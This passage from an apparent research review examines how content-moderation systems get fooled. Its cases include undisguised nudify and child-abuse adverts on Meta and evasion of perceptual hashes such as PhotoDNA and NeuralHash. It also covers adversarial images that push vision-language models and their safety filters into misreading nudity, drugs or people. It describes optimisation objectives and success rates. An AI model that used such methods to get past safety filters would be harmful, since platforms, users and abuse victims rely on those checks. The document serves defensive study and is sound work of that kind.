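| Indicator, in a follow-up less than a month after that first report | Over 1,000 for nudify services, over 2,000 for "AI girlfriend" apps | Removed them after Indicator reported them |
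| Indicator, from February 2026 | 11,336 for nudify websites | Removed 85.7%, took no action on 1,616 |
| Tech Transparency Project, July 2026 | Over 7,600 for nudify apps, from 43 Facebook pages | Removed many, but some pages went on advertising |
| Tech Transparency Project, September 2026 | 332 with child sexual abuse imagery | Removed 183 by 1 September and the other 149 after hearing from the researchers |

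The counts may overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

The 85.7% figure is not a detection rate, because it leaves out whatever the platform stopped before publication, as the Tieba figures do, but also counts an advert as removed even if Meta acted only after it had run. Some of the adverts in the September report ran for one to four days. An advertiser who needs only a few days of exposure gets most of what they paid for even if the advert is later removed.

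Many of these adverts were openly sexual. Indicator describes AI-generated women baring their breasts and performing sexual acts. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM* quotes Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, as saying that the first 53 adverts with child abuse imagery "made no effort to mask the images". In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, San Francisco's city attorney, Chiu (2026), told Meta that his office had independently reviewed many of the 332 adverts and confirmed that apparent child abuse imagery had passed Meta's checks.

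This evidence has two gaps. The investigators searched for adverts they could recognise, so they were more likely to miss heavily disguised ones, and their collections can't show what share of all such adverts were disguised. They also judged by eye, so a subtle adversarial example would have looked undisguised to them, and none reported testing for one.

Meta's handling of complaints still makes hidden alterations an unlikely explanation. The researchers reported 129 of the child abuse adverts while they were running, and for 73 of them Meta replied that the advert did not break its rules. If people made those decisions, a change designed to fool a model would not have affected them. If software made them, it failed on pictures that a user had specifically reported as child sexual exploitation. Meta also removed one advert and cleared another that looked identical, although it says it has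 had technology since 2019 to detect identical and nearly identical images. Inconsistent review is a simpler explanation than an invisible difference between the two files, though such a difference is possible.

### Why a disguise was unnecessary

Meta has software that can recognise nudity. 404 Media reported that Facebook, Instagram and Threads removed posts of its news stories for "nudity" while Meta was taking money to show users explicit adverts. Meta either checks adverts differently from ordinary posts or acts differently on the results.

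One possible cause is how Meta sells advertising in China. Meta's platforms are blocked there, so Chinese advertisers buy through a small group of authorised agencies. The Tech Transparency Project cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta exempts these agencies' accounts from some enforcement and does not act immediately when its systems flag their adverts. The investigation also found that Meta estimated about 19% of its Chinese revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from adverts for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. Fortune (2025) adds that Meta attributed a quarter of all scam and banned-product adverts worldwide to China. Paul argues that Meta could stop the adverts before they run but would lose money. Meta says it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and penalises advertisers who break its rules.

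Lenient treatment of agencies probably does not explain every case. The July report linked thousands of adverts to one agency, GatherOne, but its researchers had searched for pages that named GatherOne as the advertiser. Only about 40 of the 11,336 adverts in Indicator's count seemed connected to that company. In the September report, five of the 332 named an authorised agency. These are minimum figures, because many advertisers left the payer's name blank or entered gibberish.

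Submitting many adverts may help an advertiser as much as lenient review does. If a filter stops 95% of undisguised adverts and each attempt is independent, an advertiser who submits 60 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Resubmitting the same picture would not help if the filter always gave the same answer, but Meta's differing decisions on identical adverts suggest that its review as a whole is less consistent than that. The number of adverts Meta rejects at upload is not public, so the true odds could be much better or worse for the advertiser.

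Each advert also reached few people, at least where Meta publishes the figures. The 332 adverts with child abuse imagery reached about 36,000 people in the EU and the UK, or just over 100 each. The 4,215 nudify adverts in Indicator's earlier count reached about 360,000, or 85 each. Many of the adverts also ran in other countries, so their full audience was larger. These advertisers seem to rely on running many adverts with a small audience each, so they lose little when one picture is blocked. A program could add computed changes to thousands of pictures with little extra work, but the advertisers would gain little from this while unaltered pictures get through.

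### What the advertisers did hide

Meta told Indicator that the adverts were another case of criminals changing tactics to get around moderation. This claim has some support. Meta has sued the maker of the nudify app CrushAI, accusing it of repeatedly getting around Meta's rules to buy adverts, Duffy reported for CNN in *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules*. The investigators also found plenty of deception, but it concerned who was advertising and what the product did.

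Many of the adverts came from Facebook pages for people or businesses that appear not to exist. Several pages behind the child abuse adverts used the same profile photograph of three women shopping. People paying for the adverts gave names such as "ddd" and "111". When Meta blocked adverts for one nudify website in 2025, Indicator found that the same operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts.

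App makers also deceived the app stores. Apple said that the developers of the apps in the September report had first submitted versions that followed its rules, and that the nudify functions became visible only later. The reviewers may therefore have correctly judged the versions they saw, since the forbidden functions were not visible during review.

None of this involves altering a picture, and simple checks would have caught much of it. Of Indicator's 11,336 adverts, 5,909 (52%) promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta, so blocking a list of known offenders would have stopped them. A violation also did not always end an advertiser's access. One page linked to GatherOne ran another 340 adverts after running one that Meta removed under its child exploitation policy. Baidu, by comparison, had banned or deleted most of the Tieba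 accounts that posted pornographic adverts.

The adverts rank high on the scale of evidence, since criminals used them on a working platform and investigators could count the people they reached. But they suggest that the advertisers didn't need adversarial examples, because hundreds of pictures that any nudity filter ought to catch ran undisguised. Meta said in August 2026 that it had recently introduced AI technology to block such adverts at upload, although the Tech Transparency Project found hundreds more after that. If the technology improves enough to reliably stop undisguised pictures, advertisers will have a reason to disguise them, probably starting with the noise and blur that already worked on Tieba.

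## Altered copies of known material and the systems that match them

Anyone who wants to repost a picture or video whose perceptual hash is on a platform's list has to alter it until the hash no longer matches. After the Christchurch attack of March 2019, people got copies of the gunman's video past Facebook's matching by re-editing it and making screen recordings. Researchers can also compute alterations that change a hash, and have fooled working image search engines that way. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack by anyone outside research.

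### How a platform compares two pictures

The researchers who built the *MONET* (2026) image collection used pHash, a well-known perceptual hash, to find duplicates. It works in three steps.

1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. It breaks the small picture down into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and keeps the 64 broadest.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median of the 64, and a 0 for each of the others.

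The result is a string of 64 bits. Mild compression or resizing mostly affects fine detail, so it changes few of them.

To compare two pictures, the platform counts the positions at which their strings differ. This count is the Hamming distance, and the platform declares a match if it is no higher than a chosen limit. Take two invented 16-bit strings:

- Stored picture: 1011 0010 1101 0001
- Upload: 1011 0110 1101 0011

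They differ at the sixth and fifteenth bits, so the distance is 2. Researchers often divide it by the length of the string, which here gives 2/16 = 0.125. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, use this normalised distance. For two strings *a* and *b* it is

$$D(a,b) = \frac{\#\{\,i : a_i \neq b_i\,\}}{k}$$

where *k* is the number of bits in each string and # counts the positions *i* at which they differ.

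Suppose this upload is a compressed copy of the stored picture, and two more uploads arrive.

| Upload | Bit string | Distance | Limit of 3 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 1011 0110 1101 0011 | 2 | Match | Match |
| Heavily edited copy | 1001 0111 1100 0011 | 5 | Missed copy | Match |
| Unrelated picture | 1010 0110 0101 1001 | 4 | No match | False match |

No limit gets all three right, because the unrelated picture is closer to the stored one than the edited copy is. Real hashes are longer but have the same problem. *MONET* includes unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bee and a coffee mug, whose 64-bit hashes differ by a single bit.

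Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many platforms use to find child sexual abuse material, shows the same trade-off. It appears to describe a picture by 144 numbers that record how brightness changes across the image (Steinebach, 2024, *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*). Software usually compares two pictures by the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) compared 202,599 celebrity photographs with one another. With a distance limit of 150, PhotoDNA made one false match and missed about 24% of at least 4,629 duplicates. With a limit of 175, it missed about 18% but made 32 false matches. The duplicates included separate shots in nearly the same pose, so PhotoDNA probably missed a smaller share of true copies.

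An attacker can exploit either kind of error. Evasion means altering a copy until more bits differ than the limit allows, and it doesn't matter which bits. With a limit of 3, the compressed copy needs only two more wrong bits. A planted collision means altering a harmless picture until it matches a forbidden one. Two unrelated 16-bit strings differ in about eight places on average, so the attacker has to correct at least five of those eight without changing the bits that already match. Evasion is therefore easier, as dodging is easier than impersonation in face recognition. Raising the limit makes evasion harder and planted collisions easier.

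### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. The company's classifiers did not detect the footage because their training data contained too few similar examples. The video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of the forum 8chan had linked to a copy on a file-sharing site.

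Facebook hashed the original video so that its software could block similar ones. According to the company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. A second company statement, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), reports that about 300,000 copies were removed after posting and that there were more than 800 visually distinct versions.

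About one in five of the copies that Facebook removed had therefore got past the check at upload. The true share may be higher, because the totals leave out copies that Facebook never found. The totals may also include edited versions that showed no graphic content, since a Facebook spokeswoman told The Independent that the company was removing those too.

Even if the first upload of each of the 800 versions got through, that would explain only 800 of the 300,000 copies. The others must have been repeat uploads of versions Facebook had not yet hashed, or copies with smaller differences that still exceeded the limit. How quickly Facebook found and hashed each new version may have mattered as much as how well people disguised it.

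Rosen describes two groups of uploaders. A "core community of bad actors" kept uploading versions they had edited to defeat Facebook's detection. A broader group unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television, recording a computer screen or sharing a short clip. Websites also re-cut the video into new formats. Many copies showed the bookmarks toolbar from one screen recording, which matched the material posted to 8chan. Facebook did not say how many of the 800 versions came from each group, so they cannot all be counted as attempts at evasion.

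The deliberate edits belong in the third grade of evidence, use on a working system, though Facebook is the only source for them. Neither statement describes the edits or mentions computed changes. People who filmed their televisions got past the same software by accident, so people trying to evade it had little need for computed changes.

Facebook responded by adding experimental audio matching, which could recognise the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much to match. Changing only the picture does not defeat this check, whether the change is computed or made by hand. Facebook also shared the 800 versions with other platforms through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and began experimenting with systematically sharing links to copies.

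### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known child abuse images in the photos people upload to iCloud, its storage service. The plan relied on NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to turn a picture into 96 bits (Apple, 2021).

1. The phone hashes each photograph and compares it with an encrypted database of hashes from child-safety organisations. Neither the phone nor Apple learns the result yet.
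2. When an account reaches about 30 matches, Apple's servers can decrypt low-resolution versions of the matching photographs.
3. A second, independent hash checks these versions, specifically to catch pictures that somebody has altered to fool NeuralHash.
4. Apple's reviewers look at whatever still matches, and report the account only if they see child abuse.

Within weeks, a developer extracted NeuralHash from iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone operating system already in use, and rebuilt it. Another user then produced two different pictures with the same hash. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported Apple's reply that the extracted version was not final, and that a second hash and human reviewers would catch such cases.

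The point about the version was weak because Apple also planned to put the final NeuralHash on every phone. It had invited researchers to inspect it there, and attackers could have inspected it too.

The second hash was a better answer, because Apple planned to keep it private and attackers could not have tested pictures against it. A test published by 9to5Mac offers a little support, since the two colliding pictures did not fool CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. But the test covered only one pair, and CLIP was not the model Apple planned to use. *Atkscopes*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, later reported a single method that can both evade a match and trigger a false one against PhotoDNA, NeuralHash, pHash and Meta's PDQ. This suggests that choosing a different hash does not in itself protect a system, although a method that beats each hash separately does not necessarily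 produce one picture that beats two at once.

Apple also relied on keeping the database secret, so that attackers would not know which hashes to target. The blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that someone who knows a picture in the database can compute its hash.

The threshold of 30 matches protected mainly against accidental false matches. When Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with the real database, it found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, somebody with a million photographs would expect one false match, and reaching 30 would be almost impossible. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but nearly identical photographs could all produce false matches, and an attacker could create 30 on purpose.

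Apple never launched the system, so no one could have attacked it in use. According to Hawkes and colleagues, critics worried mainly that a government might press Apple or a child-safety organisation to add other material to the database. In August 2023, Apple said it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. The engineered collisions strengthened the case against the plan, but there is no sign that they were decisive. NeuralHash itself remains on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that the company has not disclosed what it is now used for.

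### Laboratory tests of evasion and planted collisions

The preprint *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for evading NeuralHash of 100% in white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the model, and 35% in black-box tests. These are averages over three sizes of alteration, the largest of which clearly degraded the pictures.

In another preprint, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) dispute how vulnerable these hashes are in practice. They limited their black-box attacker to about 5,000 queries and small changes to the picture, and compared their best results with those of earlier studies.

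| Goal and hash | Success rate of Madden and colleagues | Success rate in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, PhotoDNA | 92% | 90%, with 30,000 queries |
| Evasion, PDQ | 1% | 73%, with up to 8 million queries |
| Evasion, NeuralHash | 28% | None given |
| Planted collision, PhotoDNA | 0% | 83%, with 2 million queries |
| Planted collision, PDQ | 0% | 100%, with 600,000 queries |
| Planted collision, NeuralHash | 0% | None given |

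Madden and colleagues conclude that all three hashes are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% figure for PhotoDNA. The zero results for planted collisions are more convincing evidence of robustness. The earlier studies allowed much more distortion and counted a collision when the distance between hashes fell below 0.3 of the hash's length, whereas Madden and colleagues required less than 0.1.

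Madden and colleagues use a different limit for each goal. An evasion counts only if the distance exceeds 0.3, and a collision only if it is below 0.1. A real platform has a single limit. If that limit is 0.1, producing a collision is very hard, but a copy escapes once its distance exceeds 0.1, so the 1% evasion rate for PDQ is probably too low. If the limit is 0.3, the evasion figures hold, but the zeros for collisions may not.

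The cap on queries is also questionable, because an attacker can test altered images on their own copy of the hashing software without querying the platform. PDQ is open source, NeuralHash can be extracted, and PhotoDNA has leaked in a form that outsiders can run. The attacker would still not know the platform's match threshold or what other checks it runs.

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier defences by training a hash with mathematical guarantees. They report that if no pixel changes by more than 8/255, no alteration of any test picture can evade a match, and 95% of the pictures are provably safe from collisions. Sun and colleagues later attacked two versions of this hash with larger changes, and more than 94% of white-box attempts succeeded. Under Sun and colleagues' settings, one version also matched every pair of unrelated pictures, which would make it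 useless as a filter.

Sun and colleagues propose adding protection to existing hashes instead. Their method repeats each comparison with random noise and takes the majority result. It also subtly changes each reference picture before publication, so that copies are harder to disguise. Across eight hashes, the two measures together cut the average success rate of white-box attacks from 99% to 12% and of black-box attacks from 21% to 1%. A platform looking for abuse images or terrorist videos cannot rely on the second measure, because it does not publish the originals and offenders already have unaltered copies. With the noise alone, the rates fell only to 44% and 18%.

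### False matches that nobody planted

False matches also happen without an attacker. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical NeuralHash codes among their 202,599 celebrity photographs. Heavily blurring the photographs raised the number of collisions to 270. An equally large set of pictures without people produced none. Apple told them it had reproduced all their results.

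The photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so 12 collisions amount to one in 1.7 billion comparisons. But a platform compares each upload with its whole database, so a new portrait checked against a million similar portraits would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match. Apple's own test found a false-match rate of 1 in 33 million, but it used ordinary photographs and the real database, whereas the celebrity pictures are mostly frontal portraits that the software treats as similar. The rate for a family album full of faces could lie anywhere between the two.

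The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, who did not explain how he arrived at it. With a limit of 150, they found one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, which is not very different. But 1 in 50 billion looks far too optimistic for faces if it is read as a rate per uploaded picture rather than per comparison.

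### Recovering a picture from its hash

In an inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct a picture from its hash. This threatens privacy and involves no adversarial example, but it matters to people who trust a matching service with hashes of their own pictures. Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, lets people report sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18. Their device sends only a PDQ hash. The service received more than 89,000 hashes in 2023 and assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from one.

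Hawkes and colleagues used modest hardware to train a model on 1,000 celebrity portraits. It produced faces from PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA hashes that often shared the original's hair colour, hair length and face shape. The researchers argue that services should guard hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

Madden and colleagues found much less. Their reconstructions failed on varied photographs and had some success only with PhotoDNA hashes of faces and handwritten digits. Even the reconstructed faces were not good enough to identify anyone. A model trained only on portraits will produce a plausible face from almost any input, so a realistic face is weak evidence that the hash reveals much about the original picture. Steinebach asks how much of a reconstruction comes from the hash and how much from the training pictures. The safest reading is that a hash can reveal some features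 of a picture if the attacker already knows roughly what kind of picture it is.

### Use outside the laboratory and the cost of a false match

Researchers have used computed alterations to fool working reverse image search engines, which look for copies of a picture online. The attack was highly successful on TinEye and Bing, and moderately successful on Google and Yandex. As a test on commercial services, this is the second grade of evidence. There appears to be no record of anyone outside research using a computed evasion or a planted collision. The lack of a record is weaker evidence of absence for evasions than for collisions. A successful evasion produces no match, so the platform learns of it only if a user or another check catches the picture. Platforms would be more likely to notice a planted collision, because it produces a match and a reviewer who opens the file sees something harmless,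 although nothing obliges them to publish what they find.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists both attacks among the risks of perceptual hashing, along with tampering with the hash database. It recommends human review to catch false matches. This review works only if it happens before any penalty, and it still exposes people's private photographs to a stranger.

A false match can seriously harm the person flagged if the check fails or comes late. Steinebach warns that innocent people could be accused of sharing child abuse material, with serious legal consequences. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that a platform may suspend an account for a long time while it considers an appeal, cutting the owner off from their own data. They cite documented cases of severe harm to wrongly flagged people but give no details, so it is unclear whether a hash match caused the harm.

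Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024, measured after appeals, so it may leave out wrongly flagged users who never appealed. Nothing suggests that an attacker caused any of these errors, but a user wrongly flagged because of an attack would face the same suspension and appeal.

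## Laboratory attacks on commercial image filters and vision-language models

Pictures that match no known hash go to classifiers, and researchers have fooled commercial classifiers with computed changes to the pictures. In 2026 a team did the same to leading vision-language models, which take in a picture and answer questions about it in text. These tests on commercial services belong to the second of the four grades of evidence and are closer to deployment than any other evidence except criminal use. They test the models without most of the systems that surround them on a platform.

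### Google's benchmark of visible alterations

The 2023 benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues consists almost entirely of visible alterations, because people who hide forbidden content only need it to stay recognisable. Some of the researchers worked on advert safety at Google, and they say the alterations resemble ones they had seen attackers use against the company's image filters. They give no figures for how often they saw such attacks.

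The benchmark applies 22 alterations to everyday photographs, which a model must sort into 16 broad classes such as dogs, boats and clocks. Some alterations lay icons or text over the picture, while others swirl it, invert stripes of it or paste it onto a phone screen. The researchers looked for the settings at which one model did worst, then weakened the alterations until people could recognise at least 48 of 50 sample pictures. The benchmark does not adjust the alterations to the tested model's answers, although one alteration pastes in small patches that other researchers had computed in advance.

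Developers may train on 19 of the alterations, and the benchmark reserves the other three for testing. A model gets credit for a picture only if it is right under all three. This rule imitates an attacker who tries several alterations.

| Model | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under all three held-back alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 8.4% |
| BiT ResNet-152x4 | 97.8% | 22.7% |
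| ConvNeXt-XLarge | 98.8% | 53.4% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 61.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 88.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the other 19 alterations | 95.3% | 5.4% |
| ResNet-200, trained on the other 19 alterations | 96.1% | 6.6% |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from giving the attacker three tries. ViT-B8 classified 87%, 89% and 72% of pictures correctly under each alteration alone, but it was right on all three altered versions for only 62% of pictures. The three alterations are also among the hardest of the 22 for most models, and BiT is at a disadvantage because the researchers tuned the alterations against it.

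The last two rows matter most for a platform. After training, ResNet-50 classified 81% to 94% of pictures correctly under the 19 alterations it had seen, but almost always failed on at least one of the three it hadn't seen. ResNet is an older design, which explains some of the gap between it and the best models. But the result fits what happened on Instagram, where users switched to new patterns after Facebook noticed the dots.

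Adversarial training, which trains a model on computed adversarial examples, did not help either. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, it lowered accuracy on the held-back alterations, although it helped with seven of the other 19. Training on the visible alterations did not protect against small computed changes. A platform that gets better at detecting blur and overlays therefore can't assume it is also harder to fool with small computed changes.

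Newer models resist visible alterations better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of them with six groups of such alterations. The best, DINOv2-G, misclassified an average of 10.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly before they were altered. That figure is an average over many alterations, so it is not comparable with the all-three scores above. The attacker's success rate was about 3 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models ten times as large. Visible alterations still fool software more often than people. Six volunteers got more than 93% right on one of the hardest alterations, though their task was simpler, with ten classes.

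Both studies tested classifiers alone, on everyday objects instead of nudity or violence. Neither included account suspension, limits on attempts, recompression on upload or a reviewer. However, the simulated attacker could not see which pictures got through and adjust the next, as a real attacker could.

### Five nudity detectors

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, tested computed changes against five nudity detectors. Four were closed commercial services, and the fifth was Yahoo's downloadable model, which had caught about 40% of the real adverts in the Tieba study. The team used a surrogate, a small public network trained on everyday photographs, to compute changes to 50 sexually explicit pictures, then sent the altered pictures to all five detectors. Four of the researchers checked that the altered pictures were still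 plainly explicit.

The researchers used two standard methods. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack, while AutoAttack combines several methods, including gradient-based ones. In another test, the researchers blurred the Square Attack images.

| Detector | Detected, unaltered | Square Attack | Square Attack with blur | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
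| Clarifai | 80% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 84% | 6% | 4% | 56% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 90% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Microsoft Azure | 96% | 68% | 94% | 90% |
| Google SafeSearch | 90% | 76% | 76% | 88% |

The paper says that over 60% of the altered pictures could "fully evade detection", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. On average, a detector missed about 46% of the altered pictures, compared with 12% before alteration. The claim also can't mean that over 60% got past all five detectors, because Google's caught at least 76% in every test.

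The differences between detectors are more informative than the average. The Square Attack pictures nearly always beat Yahoo's free model but got past Google's only about a quarter of the time, so an attacker who had tested only on Yahoo's would have badly overestimated their chances elsewhere. With 50 pictures, each one counts for two percentage points, so Google's drop from 90% to 88% under AutoAttack comes from a single picture.

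Blur made Clarifai's detector worse but restored most of the performance that Amazon's and Microsoft's had lost, probably because it smoothed away the fine pattern that had fooled them. The resizing and recompression that platforms apply to uploads might weaken a computed change in the same way, but Bethany and colleagues did not test this. They also report no result for blur alone.

They also set high thresholds for detection. A picture counted as detected by Amazon's service only if it scored above 0.9, so a score of 0.85 counted as a success for the attacker. A platform might well send a picture with that score to a human reviewer.

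The paper's defence, UGuard, splits a picture into coarse and fine detail, rebuilds the fine detail from patterns learned on clean pictures, and covers whatever a classifier then finds unsafe. The researchers report that it neutralised 91% of "adversarial unsafe images found in the wild". The introduction describes these as celebrity deepfakes from the forum 4chan and self-harm images from an extremist site. Such images are not necessarily adversarial examples, so the result does not show that adversarial examples have been used outside the laboratory. The researchers also assume that the defender knows which types of attack to expect.

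The experiment leaves out much of what would happen on a platform. The team used the detectors' public interfaces as ordinary customers, so the test involved no new accounts posting pictures, no hash lists that could match the originals, and no users who could report a picture afterwards.

### How a picture made on open models fools a closed one

Adversarial examples made on a small general-purpose network transferred with mixed results in 2023. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues had much more success with better surrogates. They used several versions of CLIP, a publicly available model trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching text similar embeddings.

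A vision-language model typically has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings, and a language model, which writes an answer based on them. If an attacker can make the encoder represent a nude photograph much as it would represent a doll, the language model will reason about a doll. The attack looks for a picture *x* that solves

$$\max_x \sum_{f \in E} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),\, f(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

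Here *s* is the source picture people will see, *t* is the target the model should recognize instead, and *E* is the set of surrogate encoders. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The last condition prevents any pixel from changing by more than ε.

The researchers use several encoders so that the change will transfer to other models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nude photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the doll in every encoder. A change computed on one encoder might raise that score to 0.95 by exploiting a quirk of that network, while the score on an unseen model rises only to 0.35. If the change has to reach 0.8 on four encoders at once, it can't rely on a quirk of one network, so it is more likely to work on a fifth. The researchers also transform the picture slightly at each of 15,000 steps, so that the change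 does not depend on one exact version of the image.

In one experiment, the researchers optimised a random image to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking". A rough figure of a man with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the words, and the chatbot Grok 4.2 turned the image into a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The attack apparently works by adding faint traces of the target's content, which any model trained on similar material can pick up. This would also explain why the changes are often visible. Images meant to make a model disobey its rules transfer between models much less reliably, according to earlier studies that the paper cites.

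The method itself dates from 2016. Someone able to run public machine-learning code, or an AI agent working for them, could probably repeat it.

### Four kinds of attack on vision-language models

The researchers call their approach "AI authority laundering". The model misreads the image but still follows its rules and answers honestly, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help. They tried the approach for four purposes: spreading false claims, misidentifying people, getting past safety filters, and manipulating product recommendations.

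The main targets were six models current in early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Some tests used image generators from the same companies, the Grok assistant on the social network X, or dedicated nudity detectors. The larger tests had these results:

| Goal | Altered pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make six models call photographs of historical events fake | 8, with five attempts each | 37.5% to 100% |
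| Make four models name a chosen celebrity instead of the one shown | 90 | 22% to 54% |
| Get nude pictures past two commercial detectors | 100 | 100% |
| Get three image generators to redraw nude pictures as cartoons | 100 | 82% to 94% |
| Get Grok's image generator to undress AI-generated women | 100 | 81% |
| Get Google's image generator to depict public figures | 100 | 86% |

The result on nudity detectors is the most direct evidence about content moderation. The two services, NSFW Check and Nyckel, flagged all the original pictures with average confidence above 98% but classed every altered one as neutral. The 100 altered pictures came from only ten photographs, each altered towards five dolls and five teddy bears, so they are not 100 independent tests. Bethany and colleagues had tested five other services, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from better surrogates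 and how much from weaker detectors.

The image generators accepted the altered pictures as harmless, then drew the nudity or public figure in them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety decision depends on the embedding, which the attack has shifted, while the drawing component works from the visible content. Some of the generated pictures of public figures only resembled the person.

In the face test, the models failed to recognise the real celebrity in 84% to 96% of cases but named the attacker's chosen celebrity in at most 54%. Hiding an identity was easier than substituting a chosen one, just as evading a hash match is easier than creating a collision. The test excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which declined to identify people.

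The figures for historical photographs are harder to interpret. The researchers altered the pictures towards the text "fake news" and counted a success when a model classified the picture or event as fake. But the pictures had been manipulated, so a model that detected the noise might be right to call one fake. The paper gives no results for the unaltered photographs or for random noise of the same strength, either of which would help to show whether the attack had worked as intended or the models had detected the manipulation. The drug test avoids this problem. The researchers altered an image of an acne medicine that causes birth defects to look like a pregnancy supplement, and five of the six models answered in every attempt that it was safe to take during pregnancy, while only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine.

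Each shopping test was a single demonstration. All the models chose a $50 watch over a $440 one after the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture so that models would identify it as a Rolex. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended a watch made of sweets after they altered its picture so that models would identify it as an Apple Watch.

Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers rarely need an unnoticeable change. That holds for pornographic adverts, but someone who wants a chatbot to mislead other users needs the picture to look ordinary, or those users will be suspicious of the answer. Now that people use vision-language models as fact-checkers and shopping advisers, attackers may have a reason they previously lacked to compute adversarial examples.

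### The size of the change and other limits

Most tests allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the full brightness range. At 4/255, attempts to substitute a chosen celebrity almost never worked, although in one demonstration a change that small made most models respond unfavorably to an Apple Watch. At 8/255, the pattern was barely noticeable in some pictures and obvious in others.

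Pictures with a lot of text needed pixel changes of 32/255, or about 13% of the range, because the models relied on the words. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but failed if the user asked specifically about the text.

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds because an attacker could try many variants and keep the best. That is true for the models as tested, but not necessarily for a platform. The researchers also chose suitable sources and targets by hand.

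The tests left out most of a platform's moderation defences. The attacker risked no account with a posting history, no reviewers backed up the detectors, and users could not report the pictures. The researchers say the changes survive common image degradation, and a screenshot of an altered picture still fooled reverse image search, but they give no success rates after the recompression that platforms apply. A limit on uploads might not slow an attacker much, because they could test variants beforehand through a model's public interface or from a private account.

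The team reported the findings to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and had received no reply when it published. The paper presents use by real attackers as a future possibility and describes no case of it.

### Whether moderation by such models would be easier to fool

A platform that replaces its nudity classifier with a general vision-language model may make it easier for attacks to transfer. The makers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok keep their encoders secret, but the results suggest that these encoders represent pictures much as CLIP does, possibly because they contain open components or learned from similar pictures and captions. If many platforms relied on a few such models, one altered picture could get past all of them. An attacker could also test altered pictures on the platform's commercial model beforehand, though the platform may use different instructions and image processing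 from the public version.

On the other hand, a general model can read a caption or text in the image, which sometimes defeated the attack in the screenshot tests. It can also explain its answer. When asked whether an altered box of painkillers was safe in pregnancy, Grok gave the wrong answer but went on to discuss the acne medicine it had mistaken the box for, which would alert an attentive user. In automatic moderation, nobody reads such an explanation unless the platform arranges for it, and the attacker in that example could suppress it by asking for a one-sentence answer.

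A platform could ask the model to look for tampering. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the three models tested this way correctly identified the altered image when shown both it and the original. But moderators rarely have the original, and the researchers had not tried to hide the noise. Earlier detectors of adversarial examples have often failed once attackers adapted to them, and the paper cites a 2017 study in which researchers evaded ten.

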